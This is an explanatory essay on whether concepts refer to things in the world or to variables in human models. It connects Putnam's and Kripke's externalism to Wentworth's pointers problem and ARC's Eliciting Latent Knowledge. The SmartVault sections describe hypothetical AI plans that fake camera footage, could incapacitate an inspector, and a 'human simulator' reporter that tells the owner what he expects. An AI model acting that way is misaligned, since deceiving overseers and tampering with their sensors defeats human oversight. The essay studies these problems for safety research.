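# Do human concepts refer to things in the world or to variables in human models? Semantic externalism, the pointers problem and eliciting latent knowledge

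## The question and the two answers

Reference is the relation between a word or concept and whatever it picks out. The word "rabbit" picks out rabbits, so a person who points at something and says "that is a rabbit" is right only if it is one. Philosophers of language have long argued about what establishes this relation. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, face the same question because they want to ask AI systems questions and get true answers.

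"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that predicts very accurately what a security camera will show, using internal variables that no person uses. Someone asks the system, "Is the diamond still in the room?" Its answer can be true or false only if something determines what "diamond" refers to in the system's model.

There are two main answers to the question of what determines a concept's reference. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth treats human concepts as variables in people's own models of the world, and some of these variables may match nothing outside the models. Semantic externalism, which dates from the 1970s, holds that what a word or concept refers to depends partly on the speaker's physical and social surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head.

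### World models and latent variables

A world model is whatever a person or machine uses to infer and predict the state of the world from observations. For example, a man might wonder whether his neighbour is at home. He cannot see her, but he can see whether her lamp is lit and whether her car is in the drive. The lamp is lit nine evenings in ten when she is in, and two in ten when she is out, because she sometimes forgets to turn it off. The car is there eight times in ten when she is in, and three in ten when she is out, because she sometimes takes the train.

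A Bayes net can represent such a model as a set of variables with arrows of dependence between them. Each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, the variables whose arrows lead into it. The man's net has three variables, with arrows from "at home" to "lamp" and "car". Suppose he starts from even odds, and tonight he sees both the lamp and the car. The weight for "at home" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the weight for "away" is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the probability that she is at home is 0.36 / 0.39, or about 92%.

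"At home" is a latent variable because the man infers it without observing it directly. The 92% is his estimate, while the variable's value is whatever is really the case, if there is such a fact. If the neighbour took the train and forgot to turn off the lamp, the estimate is still 92% but the value is "away". A better view of the house would change the estimate but not the value.

Most of what people think about is latent in this sense. Wentworth points out that people infer trees, rocks and cars from the light on their retinas, and that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

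Suppose the electricity company has a model of the house that tracks the current on every circuit minute by minute and predicts better than the man can when the lamp will be on. The model has no variable for whether anyone is home. Some function of its variables may track this, for example by picking out a kettle, then a shower, then the kettle again, but there may be no such function. Anyone who wants to use the model to learn whether the neighbour is home has to find that function first.

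### Eliciting latent knowledge

The diamond question comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that people cannot check. ARC has no formal definition of "knows". One strong sign that a model knows a fact is that some feature of its computation tracks the fact and the model predicts better because of it.

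The system in the report includes a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. ARC then adds a reporter, which answers people's questions using the predictor's internal state. People can train the reporter on cases where they are sure what happened, but not on the cases that worry them most, where the camera shows a diamond and the room may not contain one.

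For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues model both the person and the predictor as Bayes nets. They expect real systems to be messier but see no reason why that would make an honest reporter easier to train. The reporter they want uses a function to translate the predictor's variables into the person's. In their example, the predictor has one variable for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is what is at that point, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The function searches the points for the diamond and returns the person's value that covers its location.

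This is easy only because the predictor's variables already include whether there is a diamond at a given point. If they held electron densities instead, someone would first have to decide which patterns of density count as a diamond. ARC calls it an ontology mismatch when the AI's model does not contain the variables in which people think. For example, an AI might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, with no variable for what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about models whose workings a person would not recognise as abstractions of any kind.

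### Concepts as latent variables

Wentworth approached the question through values. People want things to be true, not merely to seem true. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may want that friend to be living happily, even if she knows that no news will ever come. She cares about the value of a latent variable, not her estimate of it, so an AI that raised her estimate with forged letters would not give her what she wants.

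The formal version uses a textbook agent whose world model is a causal net over variables X and whose utility function u(X) scores each state of those variables. The agent picks actions to maximise the expected utility E[u(X)], calculated using its own model. It can do this without ever learning the actual value of u(X).

The trouble is that X consists of variables in the agent's model, which get their meaning from their links to one another inside it, so it is unclear what u is a function of outside the model. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and Wentworth asks what an AI should do for her if there are none. He calls talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The pointers problem is his question about how to fix this: which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond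 to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and what does "correspond" mean?

A calculation in the comments below the post makes the difficulty sharper. Take any u(X) and average out the latent variables, which leaves a new function of observations O and actions A alone:

u′(O, A) = E[u(X) | O, A]

An agent that maximises u′ behaves exactly like one that maximises u. So an AI that needs to learn whether the woman cares about her friend or only about receiving cheerful letters cannot do so from her choices alone. Her answers to questions do not show it either, because she bases them on her estimates.

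According to the latent-variable view, a human concept is a latent variable of a human world model, or a function of several, whether or not anything in the world matches it. If nothing does, a question about its value outside the model has no true answer.

### Concepts as pointing outward

Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that nothing could satisfy both of two common assumptions about meaning. The first is that knowing a term's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the term is true of. Together they imply that a speaker's psychological state determines what her words are true of.

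In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), Putnam admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he says "elm", the word is true of elms and false of beeches. Since nothing in his head separates the two, the difference has to come from somewhere else, such as the trees themselves and the other people who use the word. His better-known example is Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and is called "water".

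Tyler Burge made a related case in 1979 with a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis". He argued that the content of the patient's thoughts depends on how the patient's linguistic community uses the word. Lumen Learning's open textbook *Concepts and Content* lists Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* alongside these two works as a classic source of externalism. Kripke argued that a name can refer to its bearer through a chain of speakers going back to the original naming, even when the person using it has few true beliefs about the bearer.

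Everyone agrees that the world causes people's beliefs. Externalists make the stronger claim that beliefs depend constitutively on the world, meaning that a person's surroundings are part of what makes a belief the belief it is (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*). Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, frames the dispute as whether a property such as thinking that water quenches thirst supervenes on properties intrinsic to the thinker. If it does, two people with the same intrinsic properties cannot differ in whether they think this, but externalists say that they can.

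Externalism allows a concept to be in someone's head even though its identity depends partly on things outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with a comparison from Donald Davidson: red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. Jerry Fodor gave inner states a larger role. He suggested that two people with identical inner states share a "narrow" content, a function from a thinker's surroundings to what her thought is about. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a function is not content, since it has no truth conditions of its own. The wider debate is also unsettled. Gertler cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers sided with externalism.

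### Where the two answers part

The conflict between the two answers is easy to overstate. Wentworth grants that "tree" points to a pattern found in many places on Earth. He argues that an alien with a very different model could notice this pattern, because examining one tree tells you about others. He and David Lorell later developed this idea into a theory of natural latents. Externalists do not deny that people have inner models, and both sides allow that a person's estimate can be wrong. Wentworth also asks what these "pointers" refer to, and an externalist could offer her theory as an answer.

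The two views disagree about what makes the use of a concept correct when a person's model doesn't match the world. On the latent-variable view, a variable is defined by its role in the model, so it corresponds to whatever in the world fits that role well enough. On the externalist view, a word refers to a thing because of the speaker's relation to it, either because she learned the word from samples of it or because her community uses the word for it. She can be mostly wrong about the thing and still be talking about it. When the same thing meets both tests, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

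The man in the lamp example thinks of his neighbour as the doctor who owns the house, because her post once came to his door by mistake. But the doctor moved abroad years ago, and the woman whose lamp and car he has been watching is her tenant. He asks an AI that has all the facts, "Is my neighbour at home?" An externalist will probably say that he is asking about the tenant, because his use of the phrase has been regularly connected to her. On the latent-variable view, someone has to compare his variable with both women. The tenant fits the variable's links to the lamp and the car, while the doctor fits its links to the profession and the deeds. The right answer depends on how much each link counts, and there may be no right answer if neither woman fits well enough.

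Writing from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives some support to both answers. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A footnote in the report it announces instead maps the predictor's net to "reality" and then "reality" to the human net. Christiano and colleagues add there that they have no precise way to specify these functions, or even to say why anyone should expect them to exist.

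Their list of signs that a model has hidden something it knows has the same mixture. The question must be unambiguously about something "out there" in the world, which they label Z, and this sounds like externalism. But Z must also have observable effects that the person approximately understands. This second condition depends on the person's model, and it excludes many of the cases in which the two standards would lead to different judgments. ARC leaves open whether ELK needs a theory of reference. In the footnote, ARC allows that a better philosophical account of the correspondence might be one way to attack the problem, but doubts that it is necessary.

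### Finding the referent and training for it

What a concept refers to and how to train a model to answer questions about that referent are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. In his follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski attributes some of the confusion around Wentworth's argument to several related problems sharing the name "pointers problem", with different readers taking different ones as primary.

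In the comments below Wentworth's post, a commenter named Richard expects a very capable AI to work out what people mean by their English words, and so to contain the corresponding variables. He imagines an alien who talks with a human until both agree on what happiness is, but who still does not care whether humans are happy. He says that any pointers problem this leaves is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts. Wentworth answers that even if the right variables exist somewhere inside the AI, its designers need a way to pick them out before they can build a training signal that refers to them.

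Another commenter distinguishes two meanings of "the AI understands what I mean". The AI may have a concept that covers the same things in the world as the person's concept, or it may only be very good at predicting how the person will behave, given the words she uses. The difference should matter to both sides of the debate about reference, because an AI with only the second kind of understanding could still make false reports. It could predict without error that the owner of a diamond will say "it's still there", and output the same sentence after the diamond is gone.

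Researchers can study the training side of the problem separately when nobody disputes what the question refers to. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on twelve datasets to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. This is encouraging for ELK, but the experimenters knew the correct answers from the start. With an ontology mismatch, nobody can specify the correct answers until someone has decided what the question refers to.

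For now, Christiano and colleagues avoid that decision by restricting the problem. Their narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts. They set aside borderline cases, arguing that every method proposed so far fails on the clear ones.

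## The stolen diamond: a case where both answers agree

The question of whether a diamond is still in its vault has a clear answer. People understand what it would mean for the diamond to be gone even if they could not say how a thief took it. Externalism and the latent-variable view imply the same answer here, so the case shows how much of ELK is still hard when nobody disputes what a word refers to.

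### The vault

Christiano and colleagues place the diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, doors and other moving parts). Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them for him. The AI searches through many sequences of actions. For each one, the predictor forecasts the footage that would follow, and the AI carries out the sequence whose footage the owner would like best.

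The owner can follow some of these sequences, such as one that shuts a door on a thief. Others are too complicated, and he can judge them only by the footage at the end. A sequence that keeps the diamond on its pedestal will look good to him, but one that leaves a convincing copy there or puts a picture of the room in front of the lens will look just as good. If faking the scene is easier than guarding the diamond, the search may well select a sequence that fakes it.

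More cameras would make faking harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might get around them all, and it seems dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Sending an inspector to the vault only adds another sensor, because in the worst case the AI could incapacitate him and write his report.

They would rather use the information the predictor already has. If it forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a picture will cover the lens, the picture must be represented somewhere in its calculations, and the owner ought to be able to ask about it.

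### The owner's estimate and the predictor's

Suppose that thieves take the diamond on one night in a hundred. In nine thefts out of ten the camera shows an empty pedestal, and in the tenth the thieves slide a picture of the room in front of the lens. When there is no theft, the camera always shows the diamond. One morning the owner looks at the footage and sees the diamond. The probability that it is really there, given what he knows, is

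0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.10) = 0.99 / 0.991 ≈ 99.9%

He has made no mistake. Anyone with his information should be just as confident.

Suppose the AI is considering a plan for tonight that consists of four thousand commands to the actuators. The owner has the full list but can't understand it. The predictor forecasts that, late in the list, a vent under the pedestal will open, the stone will drop to an accomplice in the basement, and the same mechanism will move a picture in front of the camera lens. It gives a 2% chance that the mechanism jams, in which case the stone stays where it is and the camera keeps filming the real room. The footage will look the same to the owner either way, but the picture is slightly warmer in color than the room, and the predictor's forecast includes this difference.

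The predictor estimates a 2% chance that the diamond will still be in the vault, while the owner, once he has seen the forecast footage, estimates 99.9%. They are estimating the same thing from different information.

### Two reporters with the same training answers

The owner wants a reporter that passes on the 2%. To train one, he needs example questions with correct answers, so Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault for a while. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and when it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily. People label these cases, and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, finds a reporter that reproduces the labels.

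The hope is that this produces the direct translator, a reporter that translates the predictor's variables into the owner's and then reads off the answer. Tonight it would give 2% and say that the diamond will be gone.

Training could instead produce the human simulator. This reporter takes from the predictor only what the owner would see: the earlier footage, the list of commands and the forecast footage. It then carries out the owner's inference on them. Tonight it would calculate 0.99 / 0.991, as he did, and say that the diamond is safe.

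| Night | Owner's estimate that the diamond is there | Predictor's estimate | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | 99.9% | over 99.9% | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: a thief carries it off in full view | about 0% | about 0% | "No" | "No" |
| Training: a thief hangs the picture crooked | about 0% | about 0% | "No" | "No" |
| Tonight's plan | 99.9% | 2% | "Yes" | "No" |

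The two reporters give the same answers on every training night, so they have the same training error, and the data don't push gradient descent toward the direct translator rather than the other reporter. The owner can't fix this by adding nights like tonight, because he would label them wrongly.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If the owner labelled 100,000 ordinary nights by watching the footage, about 1,000 would include a theft, and in about 100 of those a picture would fool him. Because his labels record what he believes, the human simulator would match all 100 of these labels and the direct translator would match none, so training would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think these mistakes are manageable. They suggest having another AI point out how a label might be wrong, penalising an answer only when people are confident that an alternative is better, and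 rechecking the few labels that most influence the result. They focus mostly on the case with perfect labels, since a method that fails there would also fail with imperfect ones.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*, which groups the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between worlds that look identical on camera, since the human simulator must answer the same way in both. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that the owner would consider possible. In the vault, it would report a theft behind good footage about once in a thousand nights, and these reports would be unrelated to the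 actual thefts.

A cleverer proposal uses a thief who puts up a screen faster and faster, in one second, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera never records it going up. The human simulator's answer is "stolen" for the first nine attempts and "safe" for the tenth, although the last two thefts are almost the same. Penalising a reporter for such a jump seems reasonable, but it requires a definition of "almost the same" based on the predictor's internal state. A predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes what is stored but greatly changes the world it describes. The penalty could therefore fall on the direct translator instead.

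### Why both theories want the answer "no"

According to externalists, the owner's phrase "the diamond" refers to the particular stone that he bought and put on the pedestal, and that has produced the image on his screen ever since. If the plan works, that stone will be in somebody's pocket, and the answer "yes" will be false even if it matches what the owner believes.

On the latent-variable view, the owner has a variable for the diamond's location and infers its value from the footage. As Wentworth argued about the missing friend, people care about the value of such a variable, not their estimate of it. An owner who only wanted to believe the diamond was safe could hang a picture of it in front of the camera instead of paying for a vault. The variable also has a clear counterpart in the world, because one object has behaved as the owner's model expects the diamond to, for example by reflecting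 light in a certain way and staying put until something moves it. The model can also represent tonight's theft, since "in a robber's pack" is one of the locations it allows.

The direct translator's 2% is only an estimate, though it is the best one available before the event. A reporter that gives the owner 99.9% repeats what he already believed.

The two theories agree because the owner has the right concepts and lacks only some of the facts. He doesn't know about the vent, but he knows what theft is and what it is for a camera to show something other than the room. If he learned the facts, he would change his estimate but would not need to change his idea of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues choose their cases with this in mind. They treat a quick swap of the diamond for a fake as a central example of undetectable robbery, and the replacement of its atoms one at a time with new carbon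 atoms over many years as a "non-central" example. The theories would begin to disagree about the slow replacement. Someone who ties the phrase "the diamond" to the original lump of carbon has some reason to say that it has gone, while something on the pedestal still fills the diamond's role in the owner's model.

### What it takes for the predictor to know

To show that a training method fails, ARC has to describe a model that gives one answer although it knows that another is better. The vault meets the conditions for knowing already mentioned: the stone is "out there", the owner roughly understands its effects on a camera, and the predictor forecasts better by tracking it. Christiano and colleagues add others, which the vault also meets:

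- The two possible answers are far apart.
- The AI understands how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about diamonds, even in hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly, by the owner's own judgment, whenever he can tell where the stone is.
- Tracking the stone improves the forecast for tonight in particular. The predictor forecasts the warmer shade of the picture, and the forecast would be wrong if the mechanism jammed and the stone stayed in place.

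If the picture matched the room exactly, the requirement about tonight would fail, because tracking the stone would not improve the predictor's forecasts tonight. Christiano and colleagues don't consider any of the conditions necessary, so they could still say that the predictor knew. But a predictor learns to track things because doing so improves its forecasts, so it may never represent a fact that makes no difference to any footage. The happiness of a friend who will never send news is such a fact, and an honest reporter could have nothing to report about it.

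Some of ARC's conditions fit externalism, others fit the latent-variable view, and the condition about language could fit either. An externalist would say that people's use of "diamond" and the surroundings in which they use it together determine what it refers to, so an AI that has mastered the usage has only part of what it needs. On the latent-variable view, the usage is evidence about the structure of people's models. This disagreement doesn't change the answer as long as the AI has the usage right and the stone is ordinary. People judge borderline cases, since Christiano and colleagues say that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment" until someone solves the problem.

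### From the predictor to reality, and from reality to the owner

ARC's footnote 15 gives an intuitive reason why the direct translator's function might exist. The predictor and the owner both forecast the world well, presumably because the variables of each correspond in some way to what is really there, so the footnote translates between them by way of "reality". In the vault, a pattern in the predictor's variables corresponds to a stone in an accomplice's pocket, which in turn corresponds to the value "in a robber's pack" in the owner's model.

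An externalist can regard the link between reality and the owner's variable as reference itself. Someone who holds the latent-variable view may prefer to leave out reality and look for a direct match between the two models, which is one of the things Wentworth asked for. When the diamond is real, both approaches give the same function. They can give different results when the owner's variable matches nothing in reality, because the first approach then has nothing through which to link the two models.

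Christiano and colleagues can proceed without specifying either correspondence because they treat research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it fails. The breaker needs only situations where everybody can see the right answer, such as the vault or another that the report works out on the grid of the Game of Life. If a method survived all such situations, the researchers would try to construct cases in which it isn't even clear what the reporter should do.

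This order of work is sensible, and it explains why the report contains so little about reference. But a method that succeeds in the vault might still fail when the two theories disagree, because the builder could win every round of the game with a method that rests on the unstated assumption that one of them is correct.

### Asking why something looks the way it does

Narrow elicitation leaves out borderline cases, but they keep turning up. For example, an AI might make a perfect copy of something, or take it apart and rebuild it. Christiano and colleagues avoid deciding whether the result still counts as the same thing by asking why it looks the way it does.

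Suppose that the cameras show healthy people going about their lives. The owner of the cameras expects a simple causal story, in which the people are fine and the cameras are recording them. Many other stories lead to the same footage. The camera may be pointing at a moving picture, the people may be actors or automata, or tiny computers may be controlling their neurons. In each of these, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. ARC requires the AI to tell the expected story apart from all the others. When one of the others is true, the AI doesn't have to explain it, and may even attribute it to chance, as long as it doesn't claim that the expected story is true.

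Suppose an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields, with no variable for a chair that lasts from one minute to the next, and somebody asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Ordinarily it should say yes. In the person's model, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair. But if someone had swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, the answer "it's the same chair, nothing has happened to it" would be wrong, since the new chair looks the same only because someone chose it to match. The answer would be just as wrong if someone had replaced the chair piece by piece within the minute, even though people could argue about whether the result is the "same" chair.

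A strawberry is a harder case than a diamond. Suppose people ask an AI to make one atom by atom. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to say whether the result is really a strawberry, because nobody has settled which patterns of atoms count, but they do expect it to say clearly where the result came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured one came from a machine. If people can't understand how that machine works, the best explanation may be that something beyond their knowledge happened, which is enough to warn them.

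These examples favour the externalist in one respect. The new chair has every property that the owner's model predicts and fills the old chair's role perfectly, yet the AI must not pass it off as the old one, because its history is different. The strawberry's chain of plants also resembles an externalist account of natural kind words, in which a word refers to whatever is of the same kind as the samples people learned it from.

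But the person's own model determines which parts of the history matter. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain altered the electric field in a neuron. The AI is allowed to attribute his answer to randomness, because Alice had no explanation of why Bob would choose 7, so nothing in her model is false. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and a tiny machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". The AI is not allowed to say that he learned this in school, because Alice's model includes an account of how people remember facts, and here that account is false. An externalist who cares only about what is in Bob's head would find the two cases very similar. Christiano and colleagues distinguish them by what Alice's model is meant to explain.

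Narrow elicitation relies on the person's model, so it cannot separate ordinary noise from a plan that works for reasons people don't understand. For example, a brilliant marketer might choose a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. No step along the way looks wrong to the viewer, so honest answers to his questions would not expose the advertisement. Christiano and colleagues propose to handle this outside ELK, by comparing the futures that would follow from the many advertisements he might have seen. In almost all of them he thinks paperclips are a poor use of a life, so the one in which he doesn't is suspect. They say the idea needs much more work.

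They still think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety, because people don't need answers to the hard conceptual questions yet. An AI could keep them safe in the ordinary sense, as it keeps the diamond safe, and leave those questions to wiser people in the future. By the time it is unclear whether humans are alive and healthy, they argue, something has already gone wrong. If this is right, people could use ELK safely without settling the dispute about reference. But this works only if the AI can keep the world in states where human concepts clearly apply, even while it carries out plans that no human understands.

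### Asking whether the usual cause is at work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next tried to do without the translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, replaces the question "Is the diamond there?" with "Does the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason?"

The method starts from a set of nights on which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. In the predictor's forecasts for these nights, millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent from different camera angles and stays the same over time. Researchers then look for an explanation of how the predictor's parameters produce this specific pattern. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. On a new night, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If a thief puts up a picture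 of the diamond, it doesn't, because the light no longer comes from the diamond's atoms.

The explanation fails even for an atom-for-atom replica. Normally the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms hold together against small disturbances. The theft involved an enormous disturbance, which someone had engineered to leave the arrangement of atoms unchanged. ARC suggests a definition on which a robber has not stolen the diamond if, after what he does, it still appears on camera for the normal reason.

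This seems to make the theory of reference unnecessary, since nobody has to say which of the predictor's variables mean "diamond". But the method can raise a false alarm. Suppose the footage looks good on many nights. On 99.85% of them nobody touched the diamond, on 0.05% the AI foiled a thief, and on 0.1% a picture covered the lens. The researchers don't know which nights are which, but they are confident that the bad ones make up less than 0.2%. To be cautious, they accept any set of causes that accounts for at least 99.8% of the good footage, and they raise an alarm if any acceptable set fails to cover tonight. "Nobody touched it" is an acceptable set by itself, because it accounts for 99.85%. It doesn't cover a night with a picture over the lens, so the alarm correctly goes off. But it doesn't cover a night on which the AI foiled a thief either, so the alarm also goes off then, even though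 the diamond is safe.

Distinguishing a successful defence of the diamond from a mere picture of a safe diamond requires identifying what the defence shares with an undisturbed night, which is that the diamond is safe. ARC says that no approach with a single sensor can do this, because everything on the path from the stone to the screen is equally a cause of the image. Philosophers who explain reference by causes have the same difficulty explaining why "diamond" refers to the stone and not to the light it reflects. ARC proposes adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the earliest point at which the causal histories of the two readings meet. When the diamond is safe, its safety explains why both readings are normal, whether or not anyone tried to steal it. When a thief tampers with both sensors, each reading has its own cause later in the causal chain, and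 their agreement needs a separate explanation.

This brings the diamond back into the method as the common cause of several observations. An externalist should like this, because it identifies something in the world by its effect on the sensors. It also fits the latent-variable view, since latent variables are meant to explain why separate observations agree. The method still relies on human judgment to choose the sensors and to guarantee that few of the training nights were bad. ARC thought the two-sensor idea looked plausible for simple explanations, but postponed work on it until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

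### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers tested a more modest form of anomaly detection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained detectors on the internal features of models that behave differently under certain conditions, then used them to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in training. The detectors separated the two kinds of input very well on some tasks but not on all. They look for unusual activity inside the model, without the explanation of normal behaviour that ARC wants, so the results are only weak evidence about whether ARC's own method would work.

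The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has spent most of its effort on explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new and narrower goal: to estimate a neural network's average output more accurately than by running it on random inputs. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent things happen, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one separately, with about three million trials in total. ARC expects real networks to have far more complicated structure. It doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which might be as large and as hard to read as the networks themselves. An algorithm would use them instead.

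At that point ARC had methods that matched sampling for some problems about random mathematical objects. It believed it also had such a method for networks with random weights, and it had made partial progress on small networks with one trained layer. These results are still far from covering a predictor that understands a vault. *Competing with sampling* also mostly sets aside the problem of a model that is smarter than the system checking it and can fool that system, which is the problem the owner has with the camera.

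The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't abandoned its older aim, and its home page in 2026 still refers readers to the 2021 ELK report for its broader agenda. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns that the agenda has developed so much over about fifteen months that earlier public accounts leave out much of what is now central. The ELK report is therefore a first statement of the problem and a poor guide to ARC's current methods.

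In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, back as ARC's executive director, describes its plan to find explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict how the networks will behave elsewhere, and then train against any predicted bad behaviour. He is confident that such explanations exist, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is tractable. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%. In 2021 he had given perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, which is a different and easier condition to meet. In a footnote, he says he still believes that explanations would help to define a training objective by the causes of what people observe, which is the idea behind the diamond method. ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main obstacle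 to be finding explanations at all.

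## Water and its twin: the same human model, a different liquid

A town gets its water from a reservoir. One night someone drains the reservoir and refills it with a liquid that isn't H2O but looks and tastes the same, quenches thirst and keeps the fish alive. Nobody in the town could tell the difference, but the AI that forecasts the reservoir's sensor readings tracks it, because the new liquid shifts one reading by an amount that people would dismiss as noise. A resident asks the AI, "Is this water?"

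The owner of the vault lacked a fact about his diamond that would have answered his question, but the resident could learn every fact about the reservoir and still wonder whether to call the liquid in it water. According to externalism, it is not water. On the latent-variable view, the answer depends on which variable in the resident's model the word "water" names.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and seas has a different, long chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. People there call the liquid "water", and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can distinguish it from H2O. A crew from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets. After analysing a sample, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. A crew travelling the other way would report that on Earth it means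 H2O.

A modern speaker on Earth knows that water is H2O, so one could reply that the two peoples simply have different beliefs. To block this reply, Putnam moves the story back to 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and the same interior monologue, and whatever one believes about "water" the other believes too. The argument then runs as follows:

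1. Oscar1 and Oscar2 are in the same psychological state.
2. When Oscar1 says "water", the word is true of H2O and false of XYZ. When Oscar2 says it, the word is true of XYZ and false of H2O.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine what his word is true of.
4. If the meaning of a word does determine what it is true of, the two men mean different things by "water", and the difference is not in their heads.

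Putnam's argument concerns narrow psychological states, which presuppose the existence of nobody except the person who has them. Jealousy in the ordinary sense is what he calls a wide state, because a man can be jealous of a rival's regard for his wife only if the rival and the wife exist. Putnam doubts that psychology can get far with narrow states alone, but he is arguing against philosophers who thought that narrow states fixed meaning.

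One can object that Oscar2 cannot be an exact copy of Oscar1, since human bodies are mostly water. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. Suppose that pots on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, that people there call this metal "aluminum", and that only a metallurgist could tell the difference. An ordinary speaker and his double could then be identical down to the last molecule and still talk about different metals. Some people on each planet can tell the metals apart, and one might say that everybody else relies on them. There were no such experts on water in 1750, and there are none in the town with the reservoir.

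The second premise is the one people dispute. Oscar1 would have used his word for XYZ, so why should it have been false of XYZ? Putnam answers with an account of pointing. When a man points to a glass and says, "This liquid is called water," he assumes that it is the same liquid as most of what he and the people around him have called water before. If he has pointed to gin by mistake, he doesn't want anyone to accept his definition. If his assumption is true, then to be water is to be the same liquid as the stuff in the glass.

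Putnam calls this relation "sameL". He considers it theoretical, so it may take any amount of research to find out whether it holds between two samples, and later research can overturn any answer. An English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been mistaken. By 1850 English speakers would have avoided this mistake, although the meaning of the word had not changed.

Sometimes the samples are not all one liquid, so the man's assumption is false. Putnam says "fallback" conditions then apply, but he doesn't spell them out in his discussion of the glass. Jade is a real case of mixed samples. Jewellers used the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and went on calling both jade after chemists had distinguished them.

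### Kripke on gold

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of words for kinds in *Naming and Necessity*. Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, quotes the passage in which Kripke imagines a baptism of gold, where somebody points to some samples and stipulates that gold is the substance "instantiated by the items over there", or at least by almost all of them. The qualification allows for some fool's gold among the samples. From then on, the word refers to every sample of that substance and nothing else.

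Kripke opposed the description theory, on which a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. If the description of gold is "yellow, shiny, malleable metal", careless observers may mistake fool's gold for gold. The description also leaves out some real gold. Jylkkä borrows an example from Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis in which someone heats gold until it becomes a gas. The gas would have none of the properties in the description, but it would arguably still be gold. On Kripke's account it is gold, because it is the same substance as the samples.

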